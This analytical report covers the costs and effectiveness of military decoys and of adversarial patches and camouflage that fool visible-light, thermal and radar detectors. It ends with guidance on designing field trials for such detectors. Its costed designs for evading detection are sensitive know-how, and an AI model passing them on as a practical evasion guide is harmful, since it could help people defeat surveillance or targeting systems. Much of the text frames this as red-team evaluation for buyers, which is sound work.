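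Total spending is harder to establish. 24 Канал's *120 мільйонів на надувні літаки й танки* (2026) gives a headline figure of $120 million for inflatable aircraft and tanks. The figure comes from the trade-data company Import Genius and covers everything Russia has imported from China since February 2022 under a customs code that decoy makers use, including civilian inflatables and equipment for sport and tourism. Some sellers mention hundreds of completed orders. Even 1,000 orders at $500 each would total $500,000, less than half a percent of the imports, though orders may include many items or much larger models.

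*Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina* (Martelli, 2026) reports that Russia spent at least 48 million rubles, about $580,000, on replicas in 2021. Calculating a unit price would require the number of replicas.

The price of the plywood howitzer is more reliable because it is based on actual purchases. Mezha's *Plywood artillery* gives the charity's price as 17,000 to 25,000 hryvnias, or roughly $400–600, which agrees with the BBC's figure. It is still the charity's own number, published in an appeal for donations.

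### From the price of a replica to the cost of a position

A howitzer has to reach its position, and it needs ammunition, a crew and some cover. An analyst who sees a replica in the middle of a field, with no tracks leading to it and no sign of ammunition, crew or cover, has good reason to ignore it. The position also has to make military sense, and a gun that can fire more than 20 kilometres has no reason to be beside the forward trench.

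Ukrainian engineers put replica artillery where real guns would plausibly stand, hang nets and scatter rubbish. Soldiers told the BBC that wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets also help make a position convincing. One such position fooled a visiting Ukrainian commander, who asked who had ordered the guns to be placed there.

Good camouflage can reduce how much of the equipment a decoy has to replicate. Only the barrel of a well-hidden gun is visible, so a false gun position may need little more than a pipe under a convincing net. Gauss offers inflatable hangars and shelters with a heat signature, which suggest that equipment is inside without showing any.

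The following budget covers one plywood M777 for 30 days, with labour at $30 an hour as before. All amounts except the replica's price are planning assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | Plywood M777 | $550 |
| Delivery | Two people for three hours, $50 for the pickup | $230 |
| Building the position | Four people for three hours, $200 for a used net | $560 |
| Signs of activity | Two people for an hour every three days | $600 |
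| Repairs | Two hits, each needing four person-hours and $50 of materials | $340 |
| Total | | $2,280 |

The replica itself makes up less than a quarter of the total cost. Assembly adds little, since two people can put together one popular flat-pack model in three minutes without tools. Weight matters more. Ukraine's allies also send it steel M777 replicas, but these have to be towed to the front by a truck, which drones are likely to find. A pickup can deliver a plywood replica and leave quickly. Every visit to freshen the tracks exposes soldiers to the same drones, and the table doesn't account for that risk.

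Russia often attacks these replicas with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each. If nothing hits the position, it costs $1,940 a month. By Maurin's measure, which compares what each side spends, the position breaks even if it has about a 1 in 18 chance of drawing a Lancet in a given month.

Careless siting of a decoy can easily cost more than it saves. A unit that leaves a replica in a field without the rest of the position spends only $780. To illustrate with invented chances, suppose that this bare replica has a 1 percent chance of drawing a Lancet and the full position has a 20 percent chance. The unit would then spend $78,000 on bare replicas for each Lancet it drew, more than twice the price of the drone, compared with $9,700 on full positions. The extra cost might be smaller against a weapon that selects its own targets, unless its model has also learned what a gun's surroundings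 look like.

How often a decoy needs replacing depends on its material. The BBC describes inflatables as quick to install but easy to destroy. A hollow plywood gun has nothing inside to explode, and soldiers can repair it with tape and screws. If an inflatable gun costs $300 and every hit destroys it, each hit costs $530, including delivery of the replacement. A plywood gun costs $780 delivered and $170 per repair, so it becomes cheaper at the second hit, when its average cost per hit falls to $475. This assumes that the enemy doesn't become suspicious when the gun survives repeated hits.

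Funding limits the supply of replicas more than technology does. Reaktyvna Poshta's contractors can make 20 to 30 a month, and its founder, Pavlo Narozhnyi, estimates that the five brigades it supplies need about 50. At $550 each, 50 replicas cost $27,500, less than the price of one Lancet.

### Strikes on replicas in Ukraine

The clearest evidence comes from cases where both sides published video. In June 2023, Russian channels showed a drone destroying what appeared to be a Ukrainian tank. Ukrainian footage showed a soldier beside the burning wreckage, saying that the Russians had hit his wooden tank. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a Russian video of a strike on what appeared to be an M270 rocket launcher, which decoy designer Victor Talanov identifies as his own work. Talanov is in a good position to recognise it, but he benefits from the publicity. *From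 inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions a Russian strike that destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16.

Ukrainska Pravda, citing the Washington Post, reports that Russia fired at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles at fake HIMARS launchers in the decoys' first week of use in 2022. Published estimates of a Kalibr's price range from $1 million to $6.5 million, so 10 missiles would cost $10 million to $65 million. A US diplomat said that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Strikes on decoys could explain some of the excess, but so could invented or duplicated reports.

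Reaktyvna Poshta's most famous replica howitzer, nicknamed Tolya, survived at least 14 Lancets according to the BBC and 16 according to Mezha. Both numbers come from the charity. At $35,000 each, the drones would have cost $490,000 to $560,000. Narozhnyi says the charity's replicas have together drawn hundreds of Lancets, but that an exact count is impossible.

Even if all these accounts are accurate, they can't be used to estimate how often decoys succeed, because nobody releases videos of decoys that drones ignored. Na Chasi, another volunteer group, has supplied about 160 replica M777s, and estimating a success rate would require knowing what happened to all of them. Some decoys do fail, as the inflatable T-72s did. According to a Euromaidan Press summary of the report in The Times, Russia's drones and satellites can now distinguish traditional inflatables from real equipment.

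### Kosovo in 1999

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia is a useful comparison because investigators later searched the ground for wrecks. Serbian forces had made decoys, including fake artillery built from logs and old truck wheels. The US Department of Defense announced its estimate of the damage in June 1999, when the bombing ended, and NATO presented a revised count in September. In May 2000, Newsweek reported much lower figures from an unpublished US Air Force investigation.

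| Equipment | Claimed, June 1999 | NATO count, September 1999 | Verifiably destroyed, according to Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

Decoys probably account for only part of the gap between the hits NATO claimed in Kosovo and the wrecks investigators found. Serbian troops could tow damaged vehicles away before the investigators arrived, and several pilots could report hitting the same tank. NATO's own assessment attributed only a small share of the strikes to decoys, and the Pentagon disputed Newsweek's account. Kosovo is better evidence that an attacker can badly overestimate its success than that decoys work, and such overestimates make counts of decoys "destroyed" in any war hard to interpret. The campaign is not evidence about automated detectors, because it was pilots who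 looked for targets, from high altitude.

### Whether decoys fool models

The strikes in Ukraine do not show that a decoy fooled a model, because people chose the targets for the Kalibr missiles and an operator normally picks a Lancet's target. Russia's decoy drones have misled radars and the crews who watch them. Only a strike by a weapon that selects its own targets, or a log of a detector's output, would show whether a decoy had fooled a model.

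Press reports sometimes blur this distinction. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, warns that AI systems "could" mistake a mannequin for a soldier, but gives no example of this happening. Maurin, though he sells decoys, is more careful and calls the effect on classifiers only a proposal. He expects a decoy to be most likely to work the first time the enemy encounters it, because a model can later be trained on confirmed fakes to recognize them.

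Published tests of detectors on military replicas are hard to find. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness* describes a pilot field study that included decoy mortar positions, but the study used observers and ground-based reconnaissance sensors rather than detectors.

Lou and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues tested their patterns on model vehicles, which provides some indirect evidence. Both experiments depended on the detector classifying an untreated toy as a real vehicle, and in both it readily did.

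These results make it likely that an ordinary detector will also classify a good full-size replica as real. But model cars reproduce the real shape very accurately, while a plywood howitzer is cruder. The detectors also had no training in telling vehicles from imitations, whereas a military detector's training data may include fakes. A buyer who can borrow a real gun and a replica could measure the difference in detection by filming both in the same place from the same drone.

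The RAND study that found a low risk from adversarial attacks does not fill this gap, because Zhang and colleagues examined only ways of hiding a target. They left decoys for future work, citing limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference, and their main finding refers to attacks "designed to hide objects". One of their main reasons for judging the risk low was that such attacks require a great deal of knowledge about the model, but building a plywood gun does not. A supplier who cites the study as evidence that a system resists decoys is therefore misreading it.

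### Adding a computed pattern to a decoy

A computed pattern can also create false targets without imitating anything. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) introduced a "creation attack", in which stickers made the detector YOLOv2 report objects that were not there. The paper also suggested that someone might manufacture objects that a model can recognise but people cannot. Such an object could be a flat board that software reports as a tank, which would be much easier to carry than a full-size replica.

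In satellite images, the digital patches also suppressed the detection of real objects nearby, which made them "a kind of decoy", but the printed patches in RAND's desert trial had no such effect when viewed from the air. Hartnett and colleagues noted that a computed patch should have to outperform a print-out of an ordinary object, but they did not test any such print-outs. The comparison matters because a deceiver can print a photograph of a truck without access to the model.

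The pattern could instead go on a replica to raise the detector's score. Suppose a detector reports a crude plywood gun half the time, and a sticker with the pattern raises this to 90 percent. Against a weapon that selects its own targets, the sticker nearly doubles the decoy's chance of success. But if a human reviewer checks the detector's reports, they may notice the sticker. If the reviewer's chance of accepting a report falls from 30 to 10 percent, the decoy's overall chance of success drops from 15 to 9 percent.

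The sticker also adds a design cost that a plain decoy avoids. The $11,900 budgeted earlier for designing and testing a patch would buy 21 plywood howitzers, and it doesn't include the cost of obtaining the model.

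## Deceiving thermal cameras, radar and several sensors at once

A plywood howitzer that looks real to an ordinary camera at noon may not show up on a thermal camera after dark, and much of a radar pulse passes through it. An object leaves a different trace, called a signature, on each type of sensor. A deceiver who faces several sensors may have to pay to falsify several signatures, and the number depends on how the system combines the sensors' evidence.

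### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, whereas an ordinary camera records the light they reflect. Thermal cameras usually work at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres and display the radiation as a grey picture. The amount emitted depends on the surface's temperature and its emissivity, a property of the material that runs from 0 to 1. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses emissivities of 0.15 for polished aluminium and 0.90 for industrial ceramics, so at the same temperature the ceramic emits six times as much.

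Most inks and paints have similar, high emissivities, so a patch that looks garish in daylight usually looks plain grey to a thermal camera.

Sunlight is the exception, because dark colours absorb more of it and warm up. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, describe the effect with this equation:

surface temperature⁴ = air temperature⁴ + absorbed sunlight ÷ (emissivity × σ)

Temperatures are in kelvin, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A black surface absorbs about 90 percent of sunlight and a white one about 20 percent. With air at 20°C, sunlight of 500 watts per square metre and an emissivity of 0.95, the equation gives 81°C for black and 37°C for white. The real gap is much smaller because the equation leaves out cooling by the air. At night the equation gives both colours the same temperature, so the pattern fades when thermal cameras are most useful.

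Bare metal works without sunlight, but it also reflects the radiation of its surroundings:

signal = emissivity × σT⁴ + (1 − emissivity) × σS⁴

Foil on a person looks cold because the person is warmer than the surroundings the foil reflects. If a surface is the same temperature as whatever it reflects, its emissivity makes no difference and foil doesn't stand out. This could happen on the side of a truck that has stood among trees all night, though the roof would still reflect a cold, clear sky. Huang and colleagues argue that a pattern of different materials keeps its contrast as the weather changes, but they ignore reflection in their calculation and assume the object is warmer than its surroundings.

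### Hiding people from thermal detectors

The first attacks on thermal cameras used small light bulbs on a board, and later ones used heating film in clothing. Both need power. Other designers used warming or cooling pastes and aerogel, a very light insulator. One aerogel garment, with a pattern like a QR code, took seven people 15 days to make. If they all worked eight-hour days at $30 an hour, the labour alone would have cost $25,200.

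The same group has since made a much simpler garment. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed 36 aerogel squares, each 6 centimetres wide, inside a thin coat. The fabric over each square stays cooler and looks dark to the camera. Software chose the positions and angles of the squares in about six hours on a server with eight older graphics cards. The squares take up 0.13 square metres, so the 1.5-metre sheet the team bought would be enough for 17 coats. If the sheet costs $90, the coat costs $25 and the work takes three hours, each garment costs about $120.

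Volunteers wearing the coat turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. YOLOv9 missed them in 80 percent of the pictures indoors and 77 percent outdoors. With the same number of squares in random positions, it missed them in 27 and 23 percent. The net success of about 54 percentage points in both settings is good evidence that the arrangement matters, not just the insulation. However, the team counted any detection scoring below 0.7 as a miss, so a system with a lower threshold would find more of the volunteers. The coat also quickly lost its effect beyond 8 metres, and it works less well above 30°C because the squares become almost as warm as the body.

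In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used cold patches that stay at about 24°C for up to 10 hours without power. The attack succeeded against YOLOv3 100 percent of the time at 4.8 to 6 metres and 85 percent of the time at 8.4 metres. The physical test did not include randomly placed patches for comparison. If each wearer needs $5 worth of fresh patches a day, a month's supply costs $150, more than the aerogel coat.

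Aluminium foil and insulating tape are cheaper still. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly from China's National University of Defense Technology, used them to make patches that hid people in 94 percent of indoor pictures at 2 to 8 metres. The results outdoors depended heavily on the background, so the team designed one pattern for vegetation and one for city streets, and built an electronic panel that can switch between patterns. The panel has 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage.

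| Patch | Success in vegetation | Success in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 82% | 53% |
| Foil, vegetation pattern | 91% | 31% |
| Foil, city pattern | 69% | 80% |
| Panel, vegetation pattern | 82% | 42% |
| Panel, city pattern | 69% | 56% |

For someone who spends equal time in both places, the panel would succeed 69 percent of the time if it always showed the right pattern. The general foil patch would succeed 68 percent of the time, and two foil patches swapped by hand 86 percent. The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55 percent for dynamic patches, but the panel never exceeded 82 percent. So far, the panel saves the wearer from changing patches but succeeds less often than two foil patches swapped by hand.

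Thermal patterns also transfer unevenly from one detector to another. Zhu and colleagues' original coat fooled six other detectors 19 to 50 percent of the time, while a version designed using three models at once fooled them 57 to 68 percent of the time. In digital tests, Chen and colleagues hid 81 percent of people from YOLOv5 but only 24 percent from the newer YOLOv8. Hu and colleagues fooled Faster R-CNN 90 percent of the time and DETR, a transformer, 20 percent of the time on the same images.

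None of these tests hid a vehicle, and their distances are very short for a military drone. A 6-centimetre square at 8 metres looks as large as a 75-centimetre square at 100 metres. Thirty-six 75-centimetre squares would cover 20 square metres, a third of the surface of the truck assumed earlier, and cost about $810 at the same aerogel price. A truck's engine and exhaust are also much hotter than a person, so a scaled-up coat might not hide it.

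### Heat-suppressing nets and heated decoys

A heat-suppressing net is meant to make a vehicle look about as warm as the ground around it. Its layers block or scatter the vehicle's radiation, and the crew hangs it clear of the metal so that air can carry heat away. If the net touches a hot engine cover, it soon warms up and shows the engine's heat.

Suppose an engine cover is at 80°C, the ground is at 20°C, and a net at 22°C hides 80 percent of the cover. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the covered area looks on average like a surface at about 36°C. The net cuts the contrast from 60 degrees to 16, but the camera that Hu and colleagues used can detect differences of less than 0.02 degrees. The vehicle is therefore still visible, though it may now resemble a sun-warmed rock. Switching the engine off a few hours earlier may help as much as a better net.

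Removing heat evenly may not be enough either. Zhu and colleagues note that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect in their earlier work, perhaps because the cool area still has the outline of a person. A buyer testing a net should therefore record how often the detector finds the vehicle, as well as the drop in apparent temperature.

A plywood decoy soon reaches the temperature of the air, so it lacks the warm areas of a real weapon. The builder can put a heater where the weapon would be warm, such as behind an imitation engine grille. Keeping one square metre 20 degrees above the air temperature takes roughly 250 watts in a light wind. Running the heater for eight hours a night would use 2 kilowatt-hours, or about a litre of petrol in a small generator. The heater also needs a timer, because an engine that stays equally warm all night without moving looks suspicious. Sheet metal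 warms up in the sun without a heater, but it cools after sunset.

### Corner reflectors and imaging radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes received along its path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Surfaces that send the pulses back look bright, as vehicles usually do because they have many metal surfaces at right angles. Smooth ground deflects the pulses away and looks dark. SAR works at night and through cloud. At a typical wavelength of about 3 centimetres, a thin layer of ink of any colour has practically no effect.

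The cheapest way to change a radar image is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet like the inside corner of a box. Pulses bounce from plate to plate and return the way they came, over a wide range of angles. Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, which for square plates seen head-on is:

radar cross-section = 12π × width⁴ ÷ wavelength²

At a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, a corner reflector with plates 30 centimetres wide has a radar cross-section of about 490 square metres, close to the 500 square metres Zhang and colleagues cite for a reflector one foot wide. Doubling the width takes four times as much metal and makes the echo 16 times stronger. A small reflector might cost $25, including labour.

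For RAND, Zhang and colleagues simulated how such reflectors affect a detector. They trained RetinaNet to find ten types of military vehicle in SAR images, then digitally added one reflector to the centre of each vehicle.

| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

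The reflectors worked only when placed on the vehicles, and retraining removed almost all of their effect. The team concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide vehicles, partly because bright spots attract attention. But the team tested the retrained model with reflectors in the same central position, and a deceiver could move them or make them larger. The score also counts a vehicle labelled as the wrong type as an error, so the model may have detected some of the "lost" vehicles but misidentified their type.

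Reflectors are far more effective, at least in simulation, when a computer chooses their positions. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, placed 30-centimetre reflectors on and around vehicles to fool a classifier that was otherwise 99.6 percent accurate. Their deceiver does not know which direction the radar will be in, so the reflectors face outwards at equal angles. The costs are based on a price of $25 per reflector.

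| Reflectors | Cost | Vehicles misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 3, optimised | $75 | 41% |
| 4, optimised | $100 | 69% |
| 4, random positions | $100 | 7% |
| 8, optimised | $200 | 82% |

With four reflectors, the net success is 62 percentage points. All of it is due to the design, which requires a copy of the model or a good surrogate. The task was only to classify the type of a vehicle already centred in the picture, so these results are more relevant to disguising a vehicle than to hiding it.

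The two papers disagree about whether it matters that reflectors are conspicuous. Lemeire and colleagues argue that people find radar images so hard to read that an attacker hardly needs to be subtle. Zhang and colleagues expect bright spots to prompt a human review or a second look with a camera. Both can be right, because a second look depends on somebody noticing the spots, and perhaps nobody will if the software labels a launcher as a truck.

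Lemeire and colleagues also state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR recognition. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) still describes its patch only as having the potential to be physically built. *Tailor-Made Metasurface Camouflage* (2025) physically measured the radar echo from a wire-mesh target with and without a metasurface, a sheet of small elements designed to control how radio waves scatter, but these measurements did not test a detector.

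Reflectors are more obviously useful on decoys. A single bright point may pass for a vehicle on a coarse radar, but at 30 centimetres per pixel a 10-metre howitzer is about 33 pixels long and produces a pattern of bright points. A builder can imitate this pattern by covering a plywood decoy with wire mesh and adding a few reflectors where the real gun has metal corners.

### When a second sensor raises the cost

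The effect of sensor fusion on cost depends on the rule for combining detections. Suppose a system has a camera, a thermal camera and a radar. A deceiver has treated a truck against all three, with a 70 percent chance of hiding it from each, and has built a decoy with a 70 percent chance of fooling each. If the sensors succeed and fail independently, the results are:

| The system reports a target when | Truck stays hidden | Decoy is reported |
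|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 34% | 97% |
| At least two detect it | 78% | 78% |
| All three detect it | 97% | 34% |

A system that accepts a detection from any one of its three sensors is hard to hide from but easy to fool with a decoy. Requiring all three to agree makes it easier to hide from and harder to fool with a decoy. A supplier who claims that sensor fusion makes a system harder to deceive should therefore say which rule the system uses and which kind of deception it resists.

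Sensors do not always fail independently. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a fatal accident in 2018 that involved no deception, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona, outside any crossing. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. Its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, discarding the record of her movement each time. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. An object that is unusual for one model may be unusual for the others too, so a majority vote can be wrong.

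A deceiver can exploit this by making a vehicle look unlike anything in the training data, perhaps by stacking straw bales around it. If all three sensors always failed together, the truck in the example would stay hidden 70 percent of the time under every rule, and the extra sensors would not help. A buyer should test the sensors together on the same treated vehicle, because separate tests don't measure how often they fail together.

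### Patches for visible and thermal cameras together

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor and that a system with several types would probably defeat them. Researchers have since designed patches to deceive visible-light and thermal cameras at the same time.

Long and colleagues exploit the fact that different colours warm up differently in sunlight. They printed colour gradients on foam boards, photographed them with visible-light and thermal cameras, and trained a small network to predict each colour's thermal grey level. Software could then adjust the colours of a single patch to lower a detector's scores in both types of image. They printed the result on foam boards 1.2 metres square, put them on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They report that the patch worked across different distances, angles and scenes.

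At the printing price assumed for vinyl, such a board would cost about $58, no more than an ordinary patch of that size. The extra expense is the drone with both cameras that the designer needs, at perhaps $10,000, or $250 per truck if spread over 40 trucks. The thermal half of the pattern depends on the sun, which is a serious drawback for military use.

Huang and colleagues use materials with different emissivities instead, arranged like the fields of a dartboard. An evolutionary algorithm chooses the patch's position, shape and materials by trying many combinations and keeping the best. Across scenes including snow, desert and a city at night, the success rate was 54 to 59 percent, depending on the detector. Random patches reached at most 1.4 percent, and UNIAP, an earlier patch for both cameras, reached 15 to 21 percent. All of these results come from simulations that use the simplified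 emissivity model, which ignores reflection.

The fusion rule strongly affects how often a patch hides a vehicle from a system that uses both cameras. In another of the paper's tests, the patch hid vehicles from YOLOv5 in 64 percent of visible images and 77 percent of infrared ones. A system that accepts a detection from either camera would miss at most 64 percent of the vehicles, and about 49 percent if the failures were independent.

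Deceiving radar as well would be harder, because measures against different sensors can conflict. Metal pieces that look cold to a thermal camera also reflect radar, and they may act as a corner reflector where they meet another metal surface at a right angle.

### The price of each further signature

The next table adds deception of thermal cameras and radar to two earlier examples, the plywood howitzer position and the truck under a simple net. All the additions are planning assumptions for a 30-day period.

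| Signature | Decoy howitzer | Hidden truck |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | $2,280 | $2,700 |
| Heat | +$395 | +$2,700 |
| Radar | +$235 | +$1,950 |
| Total | $2,910 | $7,350 |

Heating the decoy takes a $50 heater, a $300 generator and $45 of petrol, which soldiers deliver on visits they already make to freshen the tracks. Giving it a radar echo takes four reflectors, $75 of wire mesh and two hours of work. On the truck's 150-square-metre net, a heat-suppressing layer adds $15 per square metre and a radar-scattering layer adds $10. Each layer also makes the net heavier, which adds half a person-hour of work a day.

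Under these assumptions, the two further signatures raise the cost of the decoy by 28 percent and that of the hidden truck by 172 percent. Faking a signature takes only a few convincing features, such as a warm patch or a handful of bright points, whereas hiding one means treating every exposed surface. A single hot exhaust pipe can spoil the result. The truck also loses the net's protection whenever it drives off.

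The fusion rule can matter more than these prices. Dividing the monthly cost by the chance of success gives the expected cost of one successful month. The figures below use the earlier 70 percent chance and assume that the deceiver buys whichever further signatures minimize that expected cost.

| System | Decoy | Hidden truck |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | $3,260 | $3,860 |
| Any one of three sensors | $2,760 | $21,400 |
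| At least two of three | $3,710 | $9,380 |
| All three | $8,480 | $3,860 |

Under the first fusion rule, which reports a target when any sensor detects it, adding thermal and radar sensors to a camera makes hiding a truck more than five times as expensive. It also makes a successful decoy cheaper, because each sensor gives the decoy another chance to be reported. When all three sensors must agree, a decoy costs more than twice as much as it does against a camera alone, but hiding the truck costs no more, because a crew that knows the rule can ignore heat and radar.

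## Measuring success in a field trial

The 70 percent chance of success used for three sensors was an assumption. A buyer can replace such figures with measurements by putting treated vehicles and decoys in front of the system and counting its detections. Suppose an army is about to buy a truck detector for its reconnaissance drones.

### Preparing the trial

The army should write down the conditions in which the detector has to work before anyone designs a deception, so that nobody can pick favourable ones later. It might specify ground sample distances of 3, 6 and 12 centimetres, viewing angles of 10, 35 and 60 degrees from vertical, and high and low sun. That makes 18 combinations, and adding fog would double the number.

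When flying hours are limited, distance and angle are the most important conditions to test for an ordinary camera. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal's success rate against SegFormer-B0 ranged from 11 to 17 percent across times of day, but from 4 to 69 percent across heights. Time of day matters more for a thermal camera than for an ordinary one.

The army also fixes the zoom, exposure, image compression, frame rate, detection threshold and software version, then checks that the detector finds untreated trucks with these settings. Shrestha and colleagues made this check only after photographing their die-cast vehicles. Their segmentation model had outlined the untreated vehicle well enough in just 5 of 24 photographs, so they could not calculate a success rate for that model.

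The trial needs at least one patch, one form of camouflage and one decoy, and some of these should cost next to nothing. A crude method can do more damage than a sophisticated one, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tested software that identifies speakers by their voices. A computed attack lowered its accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the computed attack was designed against transcription software, but a trial without the crude method would have missed the bigger weakness.

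The red team, which designs the deceptions, needs a fixed budget, a deadline and a stated level of access to the model. The army could allow $12,000 and four weeks. If the team works first from public information and then receives the model's weights, the difference between its two results roughly measures how much keeping the weights secret protects the model.

Someone should record each expense on the day it arises, separating design cost from unit cost. The design cost must include failed designs, because a real deceiver would probably have had failures too. If three patches fail before a fourth works, and each of the four cost $3,000 to design, the design cost is $12,000. Anything the supplier provides free, such as the model's weights, needs its own entry with an estimate of what an enemy would spend to get it. The cost of running the trial belongs in a separate account.

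The drone flies the same route past an untreated truck, a truck with a size-matched control and a treated truck. It makes the three passes within minutes of each other and in random order, so that changes in the light do not bias the comparison. Four sets of three passes for each of the 18 combinations make 72 sets, or 216 passes. At 40 passes a day and $1,500 a day for the drone and pilot, the flying takes six days and costs $9,000.

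### Controls and net success

Suppose the detector finds the untreated truck in 60 of the 72 sets. The other 12 sets don't count, since a patch cannot hide a truck that the detector would have missed anyway. In the remaining 60, the detector misses the truck with the computed patch 27 times and the truck with the control 12 times:

attack success rate = 27 ÷ 60 = 45%

rate with the control = 12 ÷ 60 = 20%

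net success = 45% − 20% = 25 percentage points

The control also corrects for chance misses. A detector that found the untreated truck on one pass might have missed it on the next, and such misses affect the control and the computed patch alike.

Leaving out the control can badly inflate a result. When Shrestha and colleagues tested two main patches against four detectors, the control alone produced between a third and nine tenths of the raw success rate. In the worst case, a patch defeated the detector FCOS 5.3 percent of the time, and an ordinary cargo marking of the same size did so 4.9 percent of the time.

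The army should still look at the raw rates. Net success measures what the computation adds, which a deceiver needs to know before paying for a design. But if any sheet of that size hides a truck 20 percent of the time, anyone can exploit that weakness in the detector for the price of the sheet.

The right control for a patch is a plain sheet or a random pattern in the same colours, and for computed camouflage it is ordinary paint over the same area.

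A decoy trial needs two comparisons: a real weapon, to measure how often the detector reports the real thing, and a harmless object of similar size, to measure how often it raises a false alarm. A blank sheet is no use as a control here, because a decoy succeeds when the detector reports it. Suppose the detector reports a real howitzer on 90 percent of passes, a plywood replica on 60 percent and a farm trailer carrying a pole on 15 percent. The replica beats the trailer by 45 points, compared with 75 for the real howitzer. If the detector had reported the trailer on 55 percent of passes, the replica's lead would have been only 5 points, and little of its 60 percent could be credited to its design.

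Filming the position with its nets, ruts and crates but no gun would also help show whether the detector is responding to the surroundings. If it is, a cheaper decoy would do.

### How many trials are enough

A trial in which every deception fails does not prove that the system is immune. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

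upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials, no successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The 13.3 percent bound applies to Shrestha and colleagues' test with die-cast vehicles only if its 21 pairs of photographs were independent. If the pairs from each of the seven camera positions would always succeed or fail together, the test effectively had only seven trials, and the bound is 34.8 percent.

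A few successful deceptions considerably increase the number of trials the army needs. To keep the upper bound below 5 percent, it needs 93 trials if one deception succeeds and 124 if two do.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trial. If the patch had failed in all 60 usable sets, the army could have put the patch's average success rate across those conditions below 5 percent. But for any single combination of distance, angle and light, the army would have at most four trials and an upper bound of at least 53 percent. A crew that knows how the drones usually fly can design a patch for the combination it expects. Testing each of the 18 combinations to the 5 percent level would take 1,062 usable sets, so it makes more sense to concentrate the flights on the two or three that look best for the deceiver.

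Measuring net success takes more trials when the effect is small. For an 80 percent chance of noticing a difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the approximate number of passes with each object is:

passes = 7.85 × [t(1 − t) + c(1 − c)] ÷ (t − c)²

Here t is the success rate with the treatment and c the rate with the control. If these are 40 and 10 percent, 29 passes with each are enough. If they are 20 and 10 percent, the army needs 197. In the example with 60 usable sets, the net success of 25 points has a 95 percent margin of about 16 points either way, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 41. (The formula and the margin both treat the passes as unpaired, which is a simplification.)

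Flying more passes does not make up for testing too few trucks. A patch might work on one truck because of the shape of its cab, and 200 passes over that truck would show only that the patch works there. Shrestha and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by vehicle, but with only three test vehicles the intervals were so wide that the test could miss a real effect. The army should use as many trucks and separately made prints as it can afford, and spread the flights over several days.

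### Frames, tracks and engagements

Successive video frames are too alike to be independent trials. If a patch fails in every frame of a one-minute video at 30 frames a second, counting the 1,800 frames as independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.17 percent on the patch's success rate, at 95 percent confidence. If the whole minute is really one trial, the upper bound is 95 percent.

The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' argument that a patch that works in 99 percent of frames cannot hide a truck from video, because the detector still finds the truck every 3.3 seconds on average. At 50 kilometres an hour, a truck moves only 46 metres in that time, so software could join the detections into a track.

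The average is correct regardless of when the failures occur, but the conclusion holds only if they are spread out, and Zhang and colleagues give no measurement to show that they are. Suppose the patch fails only when the drone passes through one unfavourable angle, once a minute, and the detector then picks up the truck for 18 consecutive frames. The patch still works in 99 percent of frames, but the truck goes undetected for 59.4 seconds at a time and travels 825 metres between detections.

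A deceiver's chance of success also depends on what the software requires before it reports a truck. Many trackers wait for several detections close together, because reporting every detection would raise too many false alarms. If the software wrongly detected a truck in one frame in 10,000, a system that reported every detection would raise a false alarm every five and a half minutes. The next table gives the chance that the truck gets through 10 seconds of video unreported under two reporting rules. In every row, the patch works in 99 percent of frames.

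| When the patch fails | One detection is enough | Three detections within five frames |
|---|---|---|
| In random, independent frames | 5% | 99.8% |
| In one 18-frame burst a minute | 82% | 83% |
| Throughout one approach in 100 | 99% | 99% |

The 3.3-second argument holds only in the top left cell, where failures are independent and the software acts on a single detection. If failures are independent but the software uses the stricter rule, the truck would be reported only about once in an hour and a half. Failures that come in bursts help the deceiver against the single-detection rule but make the stricter rule more likely to report the truck. A patch that works in 99 percent of frames may therefore be almost useless or almost perfect, depending on whether its failures cluster and which rule the software uses.

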